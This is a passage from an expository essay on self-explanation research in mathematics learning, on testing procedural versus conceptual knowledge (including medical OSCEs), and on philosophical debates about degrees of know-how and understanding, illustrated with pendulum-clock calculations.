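| Concepts | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.57) | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.19) |
| Transfer | 0.46 (0.16 to 0.76) | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.63) |

A benefit of 0.33 is fairly modest. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the average learner who explained would do better than about 63 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if explaining had no benefit. For transfer on the same day, the average learner who explained would do better than about 68 per cent. Only the benefit for transfer clearly lasted, and the estimates for later tests are based on six or seven results each. Only seven of the experiments took place in classrooms, where there was some sign of a benefit for procedures but little for concepts.

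The results also varied widely, and in some experiments the prompts did harm. One reason is that a prompt draws attention to some things and away from others. In a study of tax law, questions about principles led learners to write more about principles but do fewer calculations. In other studies, prompts that emphasised concepts reduced knowledge of procedures, and prompts that emphasised solution methods reduced knowledge of concepts.

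Explaining improved conceptual knowledge considerably more when learners had help with their explanations. In about half of the experiments, learners either practised explaining beforehand or completed a partly written explanation, for example by choosing the geometrical principle that justified a step. The benefit for concepts was about 0.67 standard deviations larger in these experiments than in the others. This fits Rittle-Johnson's experiment, where the children had no such help and mostly described procedures.

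### Is it only the extra time?

Explaining takes time that learners could spend on something else. In one experiment, those who explained took about 75 minutes and the others about 45. Fifteen of the 26 experiments gave both groups roughly the same amount of time, and Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no significant difference between their results and those of the rest. They conclude that the benefit of explaining is not simply due to spending more time on the task.

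This conclusion is less secure for procedures than for transfer. The benefit for procedures was about 0.34 standard deviations smaller when both groups had the same time, a difference larger than the average benefit of 0.28. The experiments were too few and too varied to show whether this difference was real. For transfer, the estimated benefit was larger when the time was equal, but that difference could also be due to chance.

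*Is self-explanation worth the time* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) directly compared explaining with extra practice. All the children first learned a correct procedure for equivalence problems. Some then solved problems and explained their answers, others spent the same time solving additional problems without explaining, and a third group solved only the original number of problems. The children who explained tended to know more about the structure of equations and to do better on new types of problem than those who had extra practice, but these advantages were small and appeared in only some parts of the test. Their advantage over the third group was clearer.

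Explaining may add even less when a teacher has already explained the idea. In two studies, children first heard what the equals sign means and then either explained their answers or solved more problems. The two groups learned about equally well. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lesson had already supplied the connections the children would otherwise have had to make themselves. They doubt the same would be true of a procedure like dividing fractions, which few pupils could invent even if they understood the concept.

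### Self-explanation in other subjects

A larger meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) also covered subjects other than mathematics. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, which would put the average learner who explained ahead of about 71 per cent of the others.

The kind of task may partly explain the higher figure. The benefit was 0.79 when learners studied a text, 0.48 when they solved problems, and 0.36 when they studied worked examples (problems with the full solution written out). Mathematics lessons rely heavily on problems and worked examples, and the figures for those two tasks are closer to what the meta-analysis of mathematics found.

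The wording of the prompt also seemed to matter. According to Clearing House Unterricht, the benefit was 0.87 when prompts asked learners to develop a concept and 0.42 when they asked learners to justify something, such as a choice or a step. The figures come from different experiments, so the materials or the learners could also account for some of the gap.

Evidence about worked examples in mathematics is less favourable to prompts for explanation. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* reports that worked examples have a medium-sized benefit, but that the benefit was smaller in studies that added prompts to explain them. Correct examples alone also had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. This seems to conflict with Rittle-Johnson and colleagues' advice that pupils explain why common mistakes are wrong, although they say that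 only a few studies support it. A clearly written example may already show most of the reasoning, in which case a prompt mainly adds work.

### Explanations from a teacher or a text

A learner can also read or hear an explanation instead of producing one. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that, in the few mathematics studies that compared the two, learners who were given an explanation of why a procedure worked learned about as much as those who explained it themselves. Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 meta-analysis that included other subjects. Such explanations added little on average when learners already had worked examples to study. When they did help, they more often improved learners' grasp of the concepts than their skill with the procedures.

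Teachers' explanations can still be useful despite these results. The learners in the studies could already infer much of the explanation from examples, whereas the children in Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's experiment had been adding up the wrong numbers, and a few sentences about the equals sign enabled most of them to find a correct procedure. Giving pupils an explanation also usually takes less time than having them work one out, and it avoids the risk that they will invent a wrong one. In the mathematics studies that compared the two approaches, learners often had trouble producing correct explanations and received no help with them. Explaining for themselves might have had the advantage if they had received help.

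## How can a test show which of the two a learner has gained?

The mathematics studies depend on tests that are supposed to measure either procedures or concepts. But a pupil may work out the right answer, remember it or guess it, and the written answer looks the same in each case. A useful test therefore needs items that people with different kinds of knowledge would answer differently.

### What counts as evidence

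The best evidence of know-how is success under varied conditions. A person who has learned only to give the nut under the bob one full turn to the right might correct one slow clock, but so might someone turning it at random. A better test would include one clock that loses five minutes a day and another that gains two, and let the person check them the next day and correct any mistake. Many of the sugar-factory managers would have passed a test that used only the situations they had practised.

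Failure is harder to interpret, because a person who knows how to regulate a clock may fail only because they can't loosen a rusty nut. A poor description of the method doesn't prove ignorance either, as the ball players showed.

Correct answers are evidence that someone knows a fact. Asking for the same fact in several forms helps to rule out recitation. Ryle gives the example of a man who knew the distance from Oxford to Henley only as an entry in a list.

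Learners give evidence that they understand why something happens when they produce new explanations, make predictions about new cases and answer what-if questions. The tester should also ask for reasons, because a correct prediction can be a guess. If a clock can only gain or lose time, someone who guesses which it will do will be right half the time.

### Six items about one explanation

Hills's list of six abilities can serve as a test plan. Suppose a lesson explains why a clock with a steel pendulum rod loses time in hot weather. Heat lengthens the rod, a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and the hands advance a fixed amount with each swing. The table gives one test item for each ability.

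| Ability | Test item | Could a learner pass by memory alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Read the explanation again. Why does a longer rod slow the hands? | Yes, if the wording is the same as in the lesson |
| Explain in one's own words | Tell a neighbour why the clock loses time in July, without using the lesson's sentences. | Sometimes, because a learner can memorise a paraphrase |
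| Infer the effect from the cause | Heat has lengthened the rod. What will the clock do? | Yes |
| Infer the effect in a similar case | The owner moves the clock to an unheated hall in January. What will it do? | No, unless the lesson mentioned cold |
| Give the cause when told the effect | The clock has lost time all through July. What is the likely cause? | Yes |
| Give the cause in a similar case | Another clock began to lose time on the day a repairer fitted a new pendulum. What might be wrong? | No, unless the lesson mentioned such a case |

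Only the two items about similar cases clearly require more than memory, and learners can answer even those from memory once a teacher has gone over the answers. So the tester has to know what the lesson covered. This is a practical version of the problem with the girl who could memorise one more fact about batteries.

A question that memory alone would get wrong can help show the difference. For example, what would happen in July if a clock's pendulum rod were made of a material that hardly lengthens in the heat? A learner who remembers only that pendulum clocks lose time in summer will say that this one does too, while one who understands the explanation will say that the heat should make little difference.

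### Do different tests of the same knowledge agree?

Even a well-chosen test item measures several things at once. Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, asked children why it makes sense to measure petrol in decimals. A child's answer depends on understanding decimals, but also on vocabulary, reasoning and, in part, luck. The two kinds of knowledge are also hard to measure separately, because a child who understands decimals can work out a procedure on the spot, and answering almost any question about concepts requires some procedure.

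A pupil who does well on a procedural task and badly on a conceptual one may still understand the concept, because the conceptual task may be harder or contain unfamiliar words. Schneider and Stern's remedy is to use several different tasks for each kind of knowledge. If the conceptual tasks give similar results, and these differ from the results of the procedural tasks, there is good reason to think the two sets of tasks measure different things.

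They tried this with children in Berlin who were learning to place decimals on a line from 0 to 1. Earlier researchers had used all eight types of task:

- **Concepts.** The children judged descriptions of ways to place a number, matched decimals to shaded pie charts, chose the larger of two decimals, and answered written questions about decimals in general.
- **Procedures.** The researchers measured how accurately the children placed decimals on the line and how quickly they did so. They also measured how much faster the children were at this than at the reverse task of naming the number at a given position, and how much accuracy suffered when the children had to count names over headphones at the same time.

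In the first study, 84 fifth-graders took all the tests before and after a short lesson. One group heard an explanation of decimals and compared them with pictures and fractions. Another memorised the positions of five decimals and then practised placing 80 more without being told whether they were right. A third group worked on a text about elephants.

Only two of the eight tasks gave the expected result. Scores on the written questions rose from 16.5 to 27 per cent after the lesson on concepts, but by less than four points in the other groups. Accuracy on the other task rose from 56.5 to 83.5 per cent after practice, but by only about 11 points after the lesson on concepts and 14 after the text about elephants. A researcher who used only these two tasks would have concluded that each lesson taught what it was meant to teach, but the lessons would have seemed to make no difference on any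 two of the other six.

The lessons were brief, so perhaps they were too weak to affect every task. In the second study, Schneider and Stern avoided this problem by giving 205 children the same computer game about placing decimals and testing them three times over about four months. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a common influence behind several scores. The common influence behind the four conceptual tasks explained between 38 and 49 per cent of the variation in their scores. The one behind the procedural tasks explained only 14 to 28 per cent. So most of the variation in every set of scores came from something other than the knowledge the tasks were supposed to share.

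Speed was a particularly poor measure because some children who did not know how to place a number clicked quickly at random, while children who did know took longer to find the right spot. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the conceptual tasks than with the other procedural ones.

The estimated correlation between the two kinds of knowledge was at least 0.93 each time, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model with one kind of knowledge fitted the scores about as well as a model with two. Schneider and Stern warn against concluding that only one kind exists, because the tasks were too inconsistent to show what either estimate measured. The subject matter may also have raised the correlation, since a child who understands decimals can easily place them on a number line. Tests of procedures with more steps, such as solving equations, might separate the two kinds better.

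The choice of task also affected which kind of knowledge appeared to lead to the other. Schneider and Stern compared all 16 pairs of one conceptual and one procedural task. In some pairs, conceptual knowledge appeared mainly to improve procedural knowledge. In others, the reverse appeared true, or each appeared to improve the other, or neither did. A study with only one task of each kind is therefore weak evidence about the order of learning. Dlugosch's meta-analysis averages over many such choices, which reduces the effect of one odd task but not of faults that many tasks share.

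### What researchers mean by conceptual knowledge

Tasks may give different results partly because researchers mean different things by conceptual knowledge. Crooks and Alibali (2014), in *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, examined 85 works that define the term and found six types of definition. About 65 per cent of the works described it as knowledge of connections, 56 per cent as knowledge of general principles, and 28 per cent as knowledge of why procedures work. A few mentioned categories, symbols or the structure of mathematics. Many works combined more than one of these.

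Crooks and Alibali also looked closely at research on equivalence, counting, and the fact that adding and then subtracting the same number changes nothing. Only about 35 per cent of these works defined conceptual knowledge, yet together they used 24 types of task to measure it.

The tasks often did not match the definitions. In research on equivalence, definitions commonly mentioned connections between ideas, but no task measured these directly. The most common task was to say what the equals sign means. This tests knowledge of a symbol, but only one work on equivalence had included symbols in its definition.

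Researchers also classify similar tasks differently. Those who study equivalence usually treat solving a problem as a sign of procedural knowledge, but those who study adding and subtracting the same number usually treat it as a sign of conceptual knowledge, because a child who understands the principle can answer 8 + 3 − 3 without calculating. To detect this shortcut, some compare how long the child takes on such a problem with how long the child takes on one where it doesn't work, such as 8 + 3 − 2.

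A right answer can also come from a habit that resembles understanding. A young child who counts some objects and then correctly answers "How many?" may have learned only to repeat the last number they said. Researchers can test this by showing the child someone who counts correctly but starts in the middle of the row. A child who understands counting should accept the result, whereas one who knows only the usual routine may call it a mistake.

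Crooks and Alibali recommend measuring knowledge of general principles, such as what the equals sign means, separately from knowledge of why a particular procedure works. They also recommend using several tasks for each. This is sensible, but the two kinds of knowledge will be hard to separate when a procedure follows almost directly from a principle, as equalizing does from the meaning of the equals sign.

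### Miller's pyramid

Medical schools have a practical reason to distinguish these outcomes, since a student who can describe an examination of a patient may be unable to carry one out. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, proposed a pyramid of four levels, each of which needs its own kind of test. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, describe how schools test the lower levels, and Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, describes the top one:

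- **Knows.** The student answers written or multiple-choice questions about facts.
- **Knows how.** The student applies facts to a case in an essay, a problem-solving exercise or a more elaborate multiple-choice question.
- **Shows how.** The student performs the task in an artificial setting, for example with an actor who plays the patient.
- **Does.** Assessors collect information about what the doctor does in normal practice.

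Students demonstrate Miller's "knows how" on paper. In philosophers' terms, it is closer to knowing how one treats a patient than to knowing how to treat one, and only "shows how" tests know-how. The two lowest levels are also hard to tell apart, which is why *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning* merged them.

Tests at the top level are rare. *Point-of-Care-ultrasound in undergraduate medical education* found that 83 per cent of 157 articles on ultrasound teaching reported tests in an artificial setting, while only four reported on what students did in ordinary clinical work. Almost half of the studies involved students who had not yet begun clinical placements, so observing them at work may not have been practical.

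The usual test of "shows how" is the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between timed stations and an examiner scores each performance, often with a checklist. *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* (Chang, Holbrook and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies that compared these exams with written ones. Of 40 correlations between total scores on the two kinds of test, 31 were below 0.40.

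*Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* (Lemoine, Sabourdin and colleagues, 2026) compared written and practical scores in paediatrics for 837 students at a medical school in Paris. The scores were weakly correlated, at 0.29 in one year and 0.21 in the next, after adjustment for differences between exam sessions. Only 45 per cent of the students in the top third on the written exam were also in the top third on the practical one, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance.

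Short practical exams are unreliable, and the one in Paris had only two stations of eight minutes each. A student may do well at one station because the case is familiar and badly at the next, which weakens the exam's correlation with any other test. A weak correlation with a written test therefore does not by itself show that knowledge on paper and practical skill are largely separate.

Jansen, Tan and colleagues (1995) measured the size of this problem in *Assessment of competence in technical clinical skills of general practitioners*. They gave 96 Dutch family doctors and trainees a two-hour, eight-station practical test and a written test about similar skills. For resuscitation, for instance, candidates had to say in the written test whether a stated rate of chest compressions was correct, while at the practical station an examiner checked whether they made the dummy's chest rise.

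Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.43 for the practical test and 0.68 for the written one. Unreliability limits how strongly two tests can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(0.43 × 0.68) ≈ 0.54

So even if both tests had measured exactly the same ability, the expected correlation would have been only about 0.54. Jansen and colleagues observed a low correlation, but it became moderate to high when they corrected for unreliability. They also cite two studies of senior medical students in which written and practical tests shared a detailed content plan and correlated at 0.88 and 0.89.

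Marks on a practical exam sometimes correlate about as strongly with marks on a written exam as with marks on another practical exam. In *Factors predicting students' performance in the final pediatrics OSCE*, the final practical exam correlated at 0.51 with an earlier practical exam and at 0.45 with the final written exam. *The Academic Backbone* analysed written and practical marks from five years of medical school and found no sign that they reflected two separate abilities. The marks divided most clearly between the first two years and the later clinical years.

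The low correlations therefore exaggerate the difference between written and practical knowledge. But even a high correlation would not show that a written exam can replace a practical one, because it would mean only that the same people tend to do well on both. A student who does well on the written exam but has never practised on a dummy may still fail to make its chest rise. However, a practical exam does not necessarily predict a doctor's later work better than a written one. Chang and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which low scores on the written part of a licensing exam predicted poor care in later reviews by other doctors, and adding the practical scores did not significantly improve the prediction.

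### Reading a profile of scores

To see how several scores can be read together, suppose Ella and Tom have had lessons on equivalence problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. They then take a test with ten routine problems of this type, ten four-option multiple-choice questions about concepts, and ten transfer problems of types the lessons did not cover.

| Invented scores out of ten | Routine problems | Concept items | Transfer problems |
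|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Ella seems to have learned a procedure that works on familiar problems without knowing why it works, so she cannot adapt it. Tom seems to understand equivalence well enough to solve new problems but is less reliable on routine ones, perhaps because he works out the method each time. Ella might benefit from an explanation of the equals sign, and Tom from practice.

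Guessing is unlikely to explain Tom's score on the concept items, because a learner who guesses every answer has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting six or more out of ten. In a class of 30 pupils who all guess, however, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one will score six or more. If two of the four options on every item are obviously wrong, a learner who guesses between the others has a 38 per cent chance of scoring at least six. Ella's score of four may be due to guessing alone, since a learner who guesses every answer has about a 22 per cent chance of getting four or more.

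The difference on the routine problems could also be due to chance. If Ella and Tom each had a 75 per cent chance of solving any routine problem, their scores would still differ by three or more about one time in five. The gap of five on the transfer problems is harder to attribute to chance.

Comparing Ella's own two scores is riskier still. Her nine and four suggest a gap between doing and understanding only if the two sets of items are about equally difficult. If most of the class also scored nine and four, the concept items may just be hard. Ella may also have scored four because she had trouble reading them. Tom's eight on the transfer problems would be weak evidence of understanding if he had practised similar ones at home, because they would be routine for him.

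Wrong answers can help decide between these readings. On the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __, the correct answer is 6. If Ella writes 9, she has probably added the 4 and the 5, applying the grouping procedure where it does not work. If she writes 12 or 18, she has probably gone back to reading the equals sign as an instruction to add. An answer of 7 looks more like an arithmetic slip, and a teacher could check by asking her how she got it.

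## Do knowing how and knowing that come in degrees from shallow to deep?

Test scores like Ella's and Tom's suggest that know-how and understanding come in degrees. People say that one swimmer knows how to swim better than another, or that a clockmaker understands clocks more deeply than their owners do. Knowledge of a single fact seems different. In one of Ryle's examples, a boy knows some of the counties of England but not others, so he knows part of a body of facts. But he cannot partly know that Sussex is an English county, because he either knows it or does not. He can, however, partly know how to do something.

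If know-how comes in degrees and knowledge of a fact does not, it seems to follow that know-how is not knowledge of a fact. *Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese 2017) calls this the argument from gradability and tries to defend intellectualism against it. Like most epistemologists, Pavese accepts that knowledge of a fact is all or nothing, though a few, including Hetherington, disagree.

### How people speak and how they learn

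The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Kremer in separating two points in Ryle's argument. The point about language is that "in part" goes naturally with "knows how to" but not with "knows that". The point about learning is that a person can learn a fact in a moment by hearing it, but a swimmer improves over weeks. Ryle thought that people speak of degrees of know-how because know-how improves gradually.

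Pavese replies to the point about language that "knows how" has two kinds of degree. A person may have more or less of an answer, as when Carla knows in part how to fix the sink. They may also have a better or worse answer. If every pupil in a class has found one way to solve a problem and Mary's is the most elegant, she knows how to solve it better than the others do.

Knowing who, where or why also comes in degrees. Someone who can name half the guests knows in part who came to the party, and a local may know better than a visitor where to find a good restaurant. Someone who knows that batteries caused a fire, but not what they set alight, knows in part why the house burned down. These are all cases of knowing facts, so the degrees of knowing how do not show that it is a different kind of knowledge.

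It is less obvious what a part of an answer is. Suppose Gianni knows a single recipe for tagliatelle al ragù, and John has learned from him how to knead the pasta but not how to make the sauce. John knows in part how to make the dish, although he doesn't know any complete recipe. Pavese concludes that the parts of an answer are facts, each of which a person either knows or does not know. John knows some of the facts that make up Gianni's recipe.

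Whether someone can know an answer in part depends on the question. If a philosophy department has moved to 106 Somerset Street, someone who knows only the street knows in part where it has moved. But nobody can know in part *whether* it has moved to 106 Somerset Street, because the only answers are yes and no. The same fact settles both questions, but only the answer to the first has parts. This explains Ryle's example well, since "Sussex is an English county" also answers a question whose answer has no parts.

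In Pavese's view, a person can know fewer ways to do something than someone else and still know how to do it better, if one of the answers they know is better than every answer the other person knows. For example, the baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera specialised in closing (finishing a game his team was winning) and relied on a single type of pitch. He knew fewer ways to close than many other pitchers did, but he knew how to close better than any of them. An answer may be better because it is more detailed, describes a better method, or represents the same method in a better way, as one computer program can be more efficient or reliable than another.

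An opponent can object that two pitchers might know all the same facts while one is still better at closing. Pavese replies that representing a task practically requires certain abilities, so pitchers who differ in those abilities also differ in what they know. Differences in strength alone do not count as differences in know-how. This reply relies on the disputed idea of a practical mode of presentation. It also makes the theory hard to test, because the only evidence that one pitcher knows a better answer may be that he pitches better.

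Ryle's point about learning is harder to answer. Pavese's account suggests that people learn gradually by acquiring more parts of a practical answer. This fits a cook who learns to make the pasta one week and the sauce the next. It also fits the caller to England whose separate dialling rules merge into one, since the new rule is more efficient. But on Anderson's account, the caller then gets faster just by using the same rule repeatedly, and it is unclear what better answer the caller has learned.

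Zhang (2022), in *Gradable know-how*, argues that Pavese has missed another way in which know-how comes in degrees, based on how reliably members of a species can be expected to succeed. The best human batters hit the ball about 40 per cent of the time. Zhang imagines a species with weaker arms whose best batters manage 12 per cent, and one with stronger arms whose best manage over 87 per cent. All three species know the same best method, but Zhang thinks the strongest knows best how to hit a baseball. It seems more natural to say that its members hit better. Zhang also imagines a species without arms, which plausibly would not know how to hit a baseball however much it knew about batting. That suggests that know-how requires a minimum of ability, but not that it increases with every further gain in strength.

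### Knowing a way of doing something

Bengson and Moffett use degrees to support their view. They point out that "Rebecca knows how to swim far better than Michael does" sounds fine, while "Rebecca knows that swimming is a sport far better than Michael does" sounds wrong. They infer that knowing how to swim is more like knowing a city, which one person can know better than another. On their view, the degrees belong to the know-how itself and not just to the answer. *Non-propositional Intellectualism* describes this know-how as a kind of understanding.

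Pavese objects that this explanation doesn't extend to learning. Someone who has learned in part how to play the guitar has come to know in part how to play it, so partly learning how and partly knowing how should have the same explanation. But people don't learn a way of playing in the sense in which they come to know a city. Nobody says that Mary has "learned Rome" just because she has learned what the capital of Italy is. This is some evidence against Bengson and Moffett, but it may only reflect a quirk of the English verb "learn", since people do get to know cities gradually.

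"Knows that" also sometimes takes words of degree, as in "She knows very well that the shop is closed". Such phrases usually describe how strong a person's evidence is, or how sure or aware of the fact they are. A coach can be much surer than a pitcher that a strategy works and still not know how to close a game as well as the pitcher does. The contrast between "knows how" and "knows that" is therefore real, but Pavese can explain most of it without giving up intellectualism.

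### Does deeper understanding require more knowledge?

On Sliwa's account, the father understands the house fire better than his daughter because he knows more. Ross (2018), in *Is understanding reducible?*, agrees that knowing more usually improves understanding, but denies that only knowledge can improve it. Ross's example takes up Sliwa's case about why eating meat is wrong. Both assume, for the sake of the example, that it is wrong.

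Annie, Brian and Carl all know that methane harms the environment and that it is wrong to support industries that harm it. None of them yet connects this with meat. Annie then reads in a reliable newspaper that the meat industry produces methane. Brian reads the same thing on a conspiracy website, and Carl reads neither. Annie and Brian can now give the same explanation of why eating meat is wrong, while Carl has none. Brian's source is too unreliable for him to know that the meat industry produces methane, but he seems to understand more than Carl.

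A defender of Sliwa could say that Brian relies on his knowledge that eating meat would be wrong if the industry produced methane. But Carl knows this too. Ross adds that if domestic cats turned out to produce vast amounts of methane, nobody would say that we had understood all along why keeping them was wrong. Another reply is that Brian's true belief brings him closer to knowledge. Ross doubts this because understanding would then increase whenever a person's source became slightly more reliable, even if the person's beliefs stayed the same.

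Ross also thinks that Brian understands just as well as Annie. People who agree with Grimm that luck can undermine understanding will probably reject this. The argument needs only the weaker claim that Brian understands better than Carl, which is harder to deny.

The example fits an account based on abilities, since Annie and Brian can now explain and infer the same things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills allows that people can have the abilities on her list to different degrees. Someone who can explain many similar cases would then understand more than someone who can explain only a few. Morita likewise holds that deeper understanding consists of more sophisticated abilities than those needed to know a cause.

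Christoph Kelp objects to accounts of this kind with the example of a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but is so passive that it never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being understands everything. A defender of these accounts can reply that the being may have abilities it never uses. If it were unable to draw any conclusion from what it knows, the defender would have no reason to accept that it understands.

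### Depth as a range of what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, offer a measure of depth for explanations. Suppose a gardener can estimate a plant's height by multiplying the amounts of water and fertiliser each by a fixed number and adding the results. This rule explains a little, because it sometimes gives the correct height the plant would have reached with more water. But it gives the wrong height if the gardener pours on a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would still hold then, so it would provide a deeper explanation.

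On this account, an explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes to the thing it explains. Covering more conditions for this plant makes the explanation deeper, but covering more plants does not. It must hold under at least some changes that would alter the outcome to count as an explanation at all, and above that minimum, depth comes in degrees.

One way to deepen an explanation is to include a condition that an earlier one left implicit. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws also cover a fall on Mars, because they include the planet's mass and radius.

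The pendulum is a similar case. For narrow swings, its period, the time it takes to swing across and back, is approximately:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Here, T is the period in seconds, L is the length in metres, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth and 1.62 on the Moon. The formula treats the pendulum as a small weight on a rod that weighs nothing. For a one-metre pendulum, it gives:

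- On Earth: T = 2π√(1/9.81) ≈ 2.01 seconds
- On the Moon: T = 2π√(1/1.62) ≈ 4.94 seconds

A clock that keeps time on Earth would therefore advance by only about nine and three-quarter hours in 24 hours on the Moon.

The formula fails for wide swings. In a narrow swing, a bob that starts twice as far out is pulled back towards the middle with about twice the force, so it covers the longer distance in about the same time. In a wide swing, the force does not increase enough to make up for the distance. If the bob starts 90 degrees from the vertical, its period is about 18 per cent longer than the formula predicts, or 2.37 seconds for a one-metre pendulum on Earth.

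The table compares four accounts of this pendulum. Each question changes one condition and leaves the others as they were.

| Account | What if it were 25 cm long? | What if it were on the Moon? | What if it started at 90 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter pendulums swing faster | Faster | No answer | No answer |
| T = 2.01√L | 1.00 s | 2.01 s (wrong) | 2.01 s (wrong) |
| T = 2π√(L/g) | 1.00 s | 4.94 s | 2.01 s (wrong) |
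| The same formula, corrected for wide swings | 1.00 s | 4.94 s | 2.37 s |

Ben, who has only read that shorter pendulums swing faster, has the shallowest of these accounts. But an explanation and a person's understanding of it can differ in depth. A pupil, for example, can put numbers into the formula correctly without knowing what gravity has to do with the swing.

Asking what happens to a pendulum's period while it is in a lift accelerating upward could help to identify such a pupil. The formula has no symbol for the lift, but a person who understands why g matters can work out that the pendulum will swing faster, as if gravity were stronger. To measure someone's understanding, we therefore need to know which questions they can answer by reasoning about the pendulum, and people's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for their answers.

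### Depth as closeness to an ideal

Kelp measures understanding by how close it comes to the ideal of complete and well-connected knowledge of the subject. Kareem Khalifa uses a related standard. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, summarises Khalifa's view as holding that scientific understanding is scientific knowledge of an explanation. On such a view, a person's understanding improves as it gets closer to what scientists know.

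The two measures of depth often give the same result, because someone closer to complete knowledge can usually answer more what-if questions. They may differ for Kelp's passive being, which has complete knowledge but might not answer any questions.

Neither measure easily ranks people who understand different things. Suppose a clockmaker can predict the effects of thick oil or a worn escapement, while a physicist can predict the effects of weaker gravity or a wide swing. Each can answer questions the other can't. An ideal provides a common standard, but we would still have to decide how much each missing piece of knowledge matters. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that depth has several dimensions, which can also compete with accuracy. For example, a rough rule based on observation may predict a plant's height more accurately than a deeper theory.

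If we measure understanding by its closeness to an ideal, it is easier to see how a false theory can improve it. Catherine Elgin uses the example of Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle. Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, but Copernicus had already improved on the theory that put the Earth at the centre. The pendulum formula is also slightly wrong for any real swing, but this need not make a physicist's understanding defective, since the physicist can use the formula without believing that it is exactly true.

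Measuring understanding by an ideal might also help Sliwa's side deal with the case of Brian, whose true belief about methane brings him closer to complete knowledge even though the belief itself isn't knowledge. Ross considers this promising, but points out that it may mean giving up the claim that understanding depends only on what a person knows. Understanding would be measured against knowledge but would not consist only of knowledge.

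### When does a person count as understanding?

Any threshold for saying that a person simply "understands" something could be very high or very low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a high one in ancient Greek philosophy. Plato and Aristotle wrote about *episteme*, which some scholars now translate as "understanding" instead of "knowledge". For Plato, it seems to have required a grasp of the basic elements of reality, while Aristotle required seeing how what we observe follows from first principles. People today set a much lower standard when they count knowing that somebody's knee hit the table as understanding why a cup of coffee spilled.

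An even lower threshold would require someone to answer only a single what-if question, which on Hu's view anyone who knows the cause can do. But this threshold would not help a teacher decide whether a pupil had understood a lesson on pendulums.

Many philosophers therefore let the context set the threshold. *Explicating objectual understanding* applies this to understanding a subject through a theory. How well a person understands the subject depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how justified they are in relying on it. The context determines how well they must meet these conditions to count as understanding the subject.

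Daniel Wilkenfeld gives the example of a student who counts as understanding history in an introductory class but not among a panel of experts. J. Adam Carter objects that the student still has some understanding among the experts, only less than they do. Carter's description seems better, because the student can answer the same questions in both settings. Ross makes a similar point about height. The basketball player LeBron James is taller than a small child, however tall someone must be to count as tall.

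Comparing how well people understand, or saying which questions they can answer, is therefore usually more informative than asking whether they understand. A teacher who needs a pass mark can base it on the questions pupils are likely to face. A clock owner should be able to say how the clock will behave in hot weather or with a longer pendulum, while a physics student should also be able to say how a pendulum would behave on the Moon or when it swings widely.

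### Skill and understanding at the clock

Suppose a clock with a one-metre pendulum loses 10 seconds a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the period has to fall by 10/86,400, or about 0.012 per cent. Because the period depends on the square root of the length, the length has to fall by about twice that percentage:

2 × (10/86,400) × 1,000 mm ≈ 0.23 mm

If one full turn of the nut raises the bob by half a millimetre, the owner should give it slightly less than half a turn.

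Clara could do this calculation and still regulate the clock badly, for example by twisting the spring as she turned the nut. Anna could learn from experience how far to turn the nut without knowing the formula. In Pavese's terms, she might learn more of the answer by finding out how to use the tray of weights, or learn a better answer, so that she needed one adjustment instead of four. She might also learn to regulate many kinds of clock instead of only her own. An intellectualist can say that Anna is learning new facts about what works, but she doesn't need to learn *why* it works.

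Clara's understanding can likewise deepen without making her any better at regulating clocks. She may learn how a pendulum would swing on the Moon or when released from 90 degrees, but her clock stays on Earth, and its pendulum swings only a few degrees to each side.

Sometimes, though, a deeper explanation is useful even for an ordinary clock. For small angles, the width of the swing lengthens the period by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle from the vertical in radians. If the swing grows from 2 to 3 degrees on each side, the clock will lose about 8 more seconds each day. Clara could predict this as soon as she noticed the wider swing. Anna would discover that the clock was slow when she next checked the time, and she could correct it by turning the nut.

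## How well do people judge the depth of their own understanding?

People tend to rate their understanding of how something works higher before trying to explain it than after. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. For example, Anna might say that she understands her clock because she has kept it on time for years, but realise that she has no idea what the escapement does when someone asks her. Researchers have since disagreed about the causes of the illusion, and have found that people can overrate their skills too.

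### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the original procedure. Each participant went through these steps:

1. Learn to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding), with the help of examples.
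2. Rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. Write a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, then rate those four again.
4. Answer a question about each of the four that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and rate them again. For a hand-operated air pump, such a question might be how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber.
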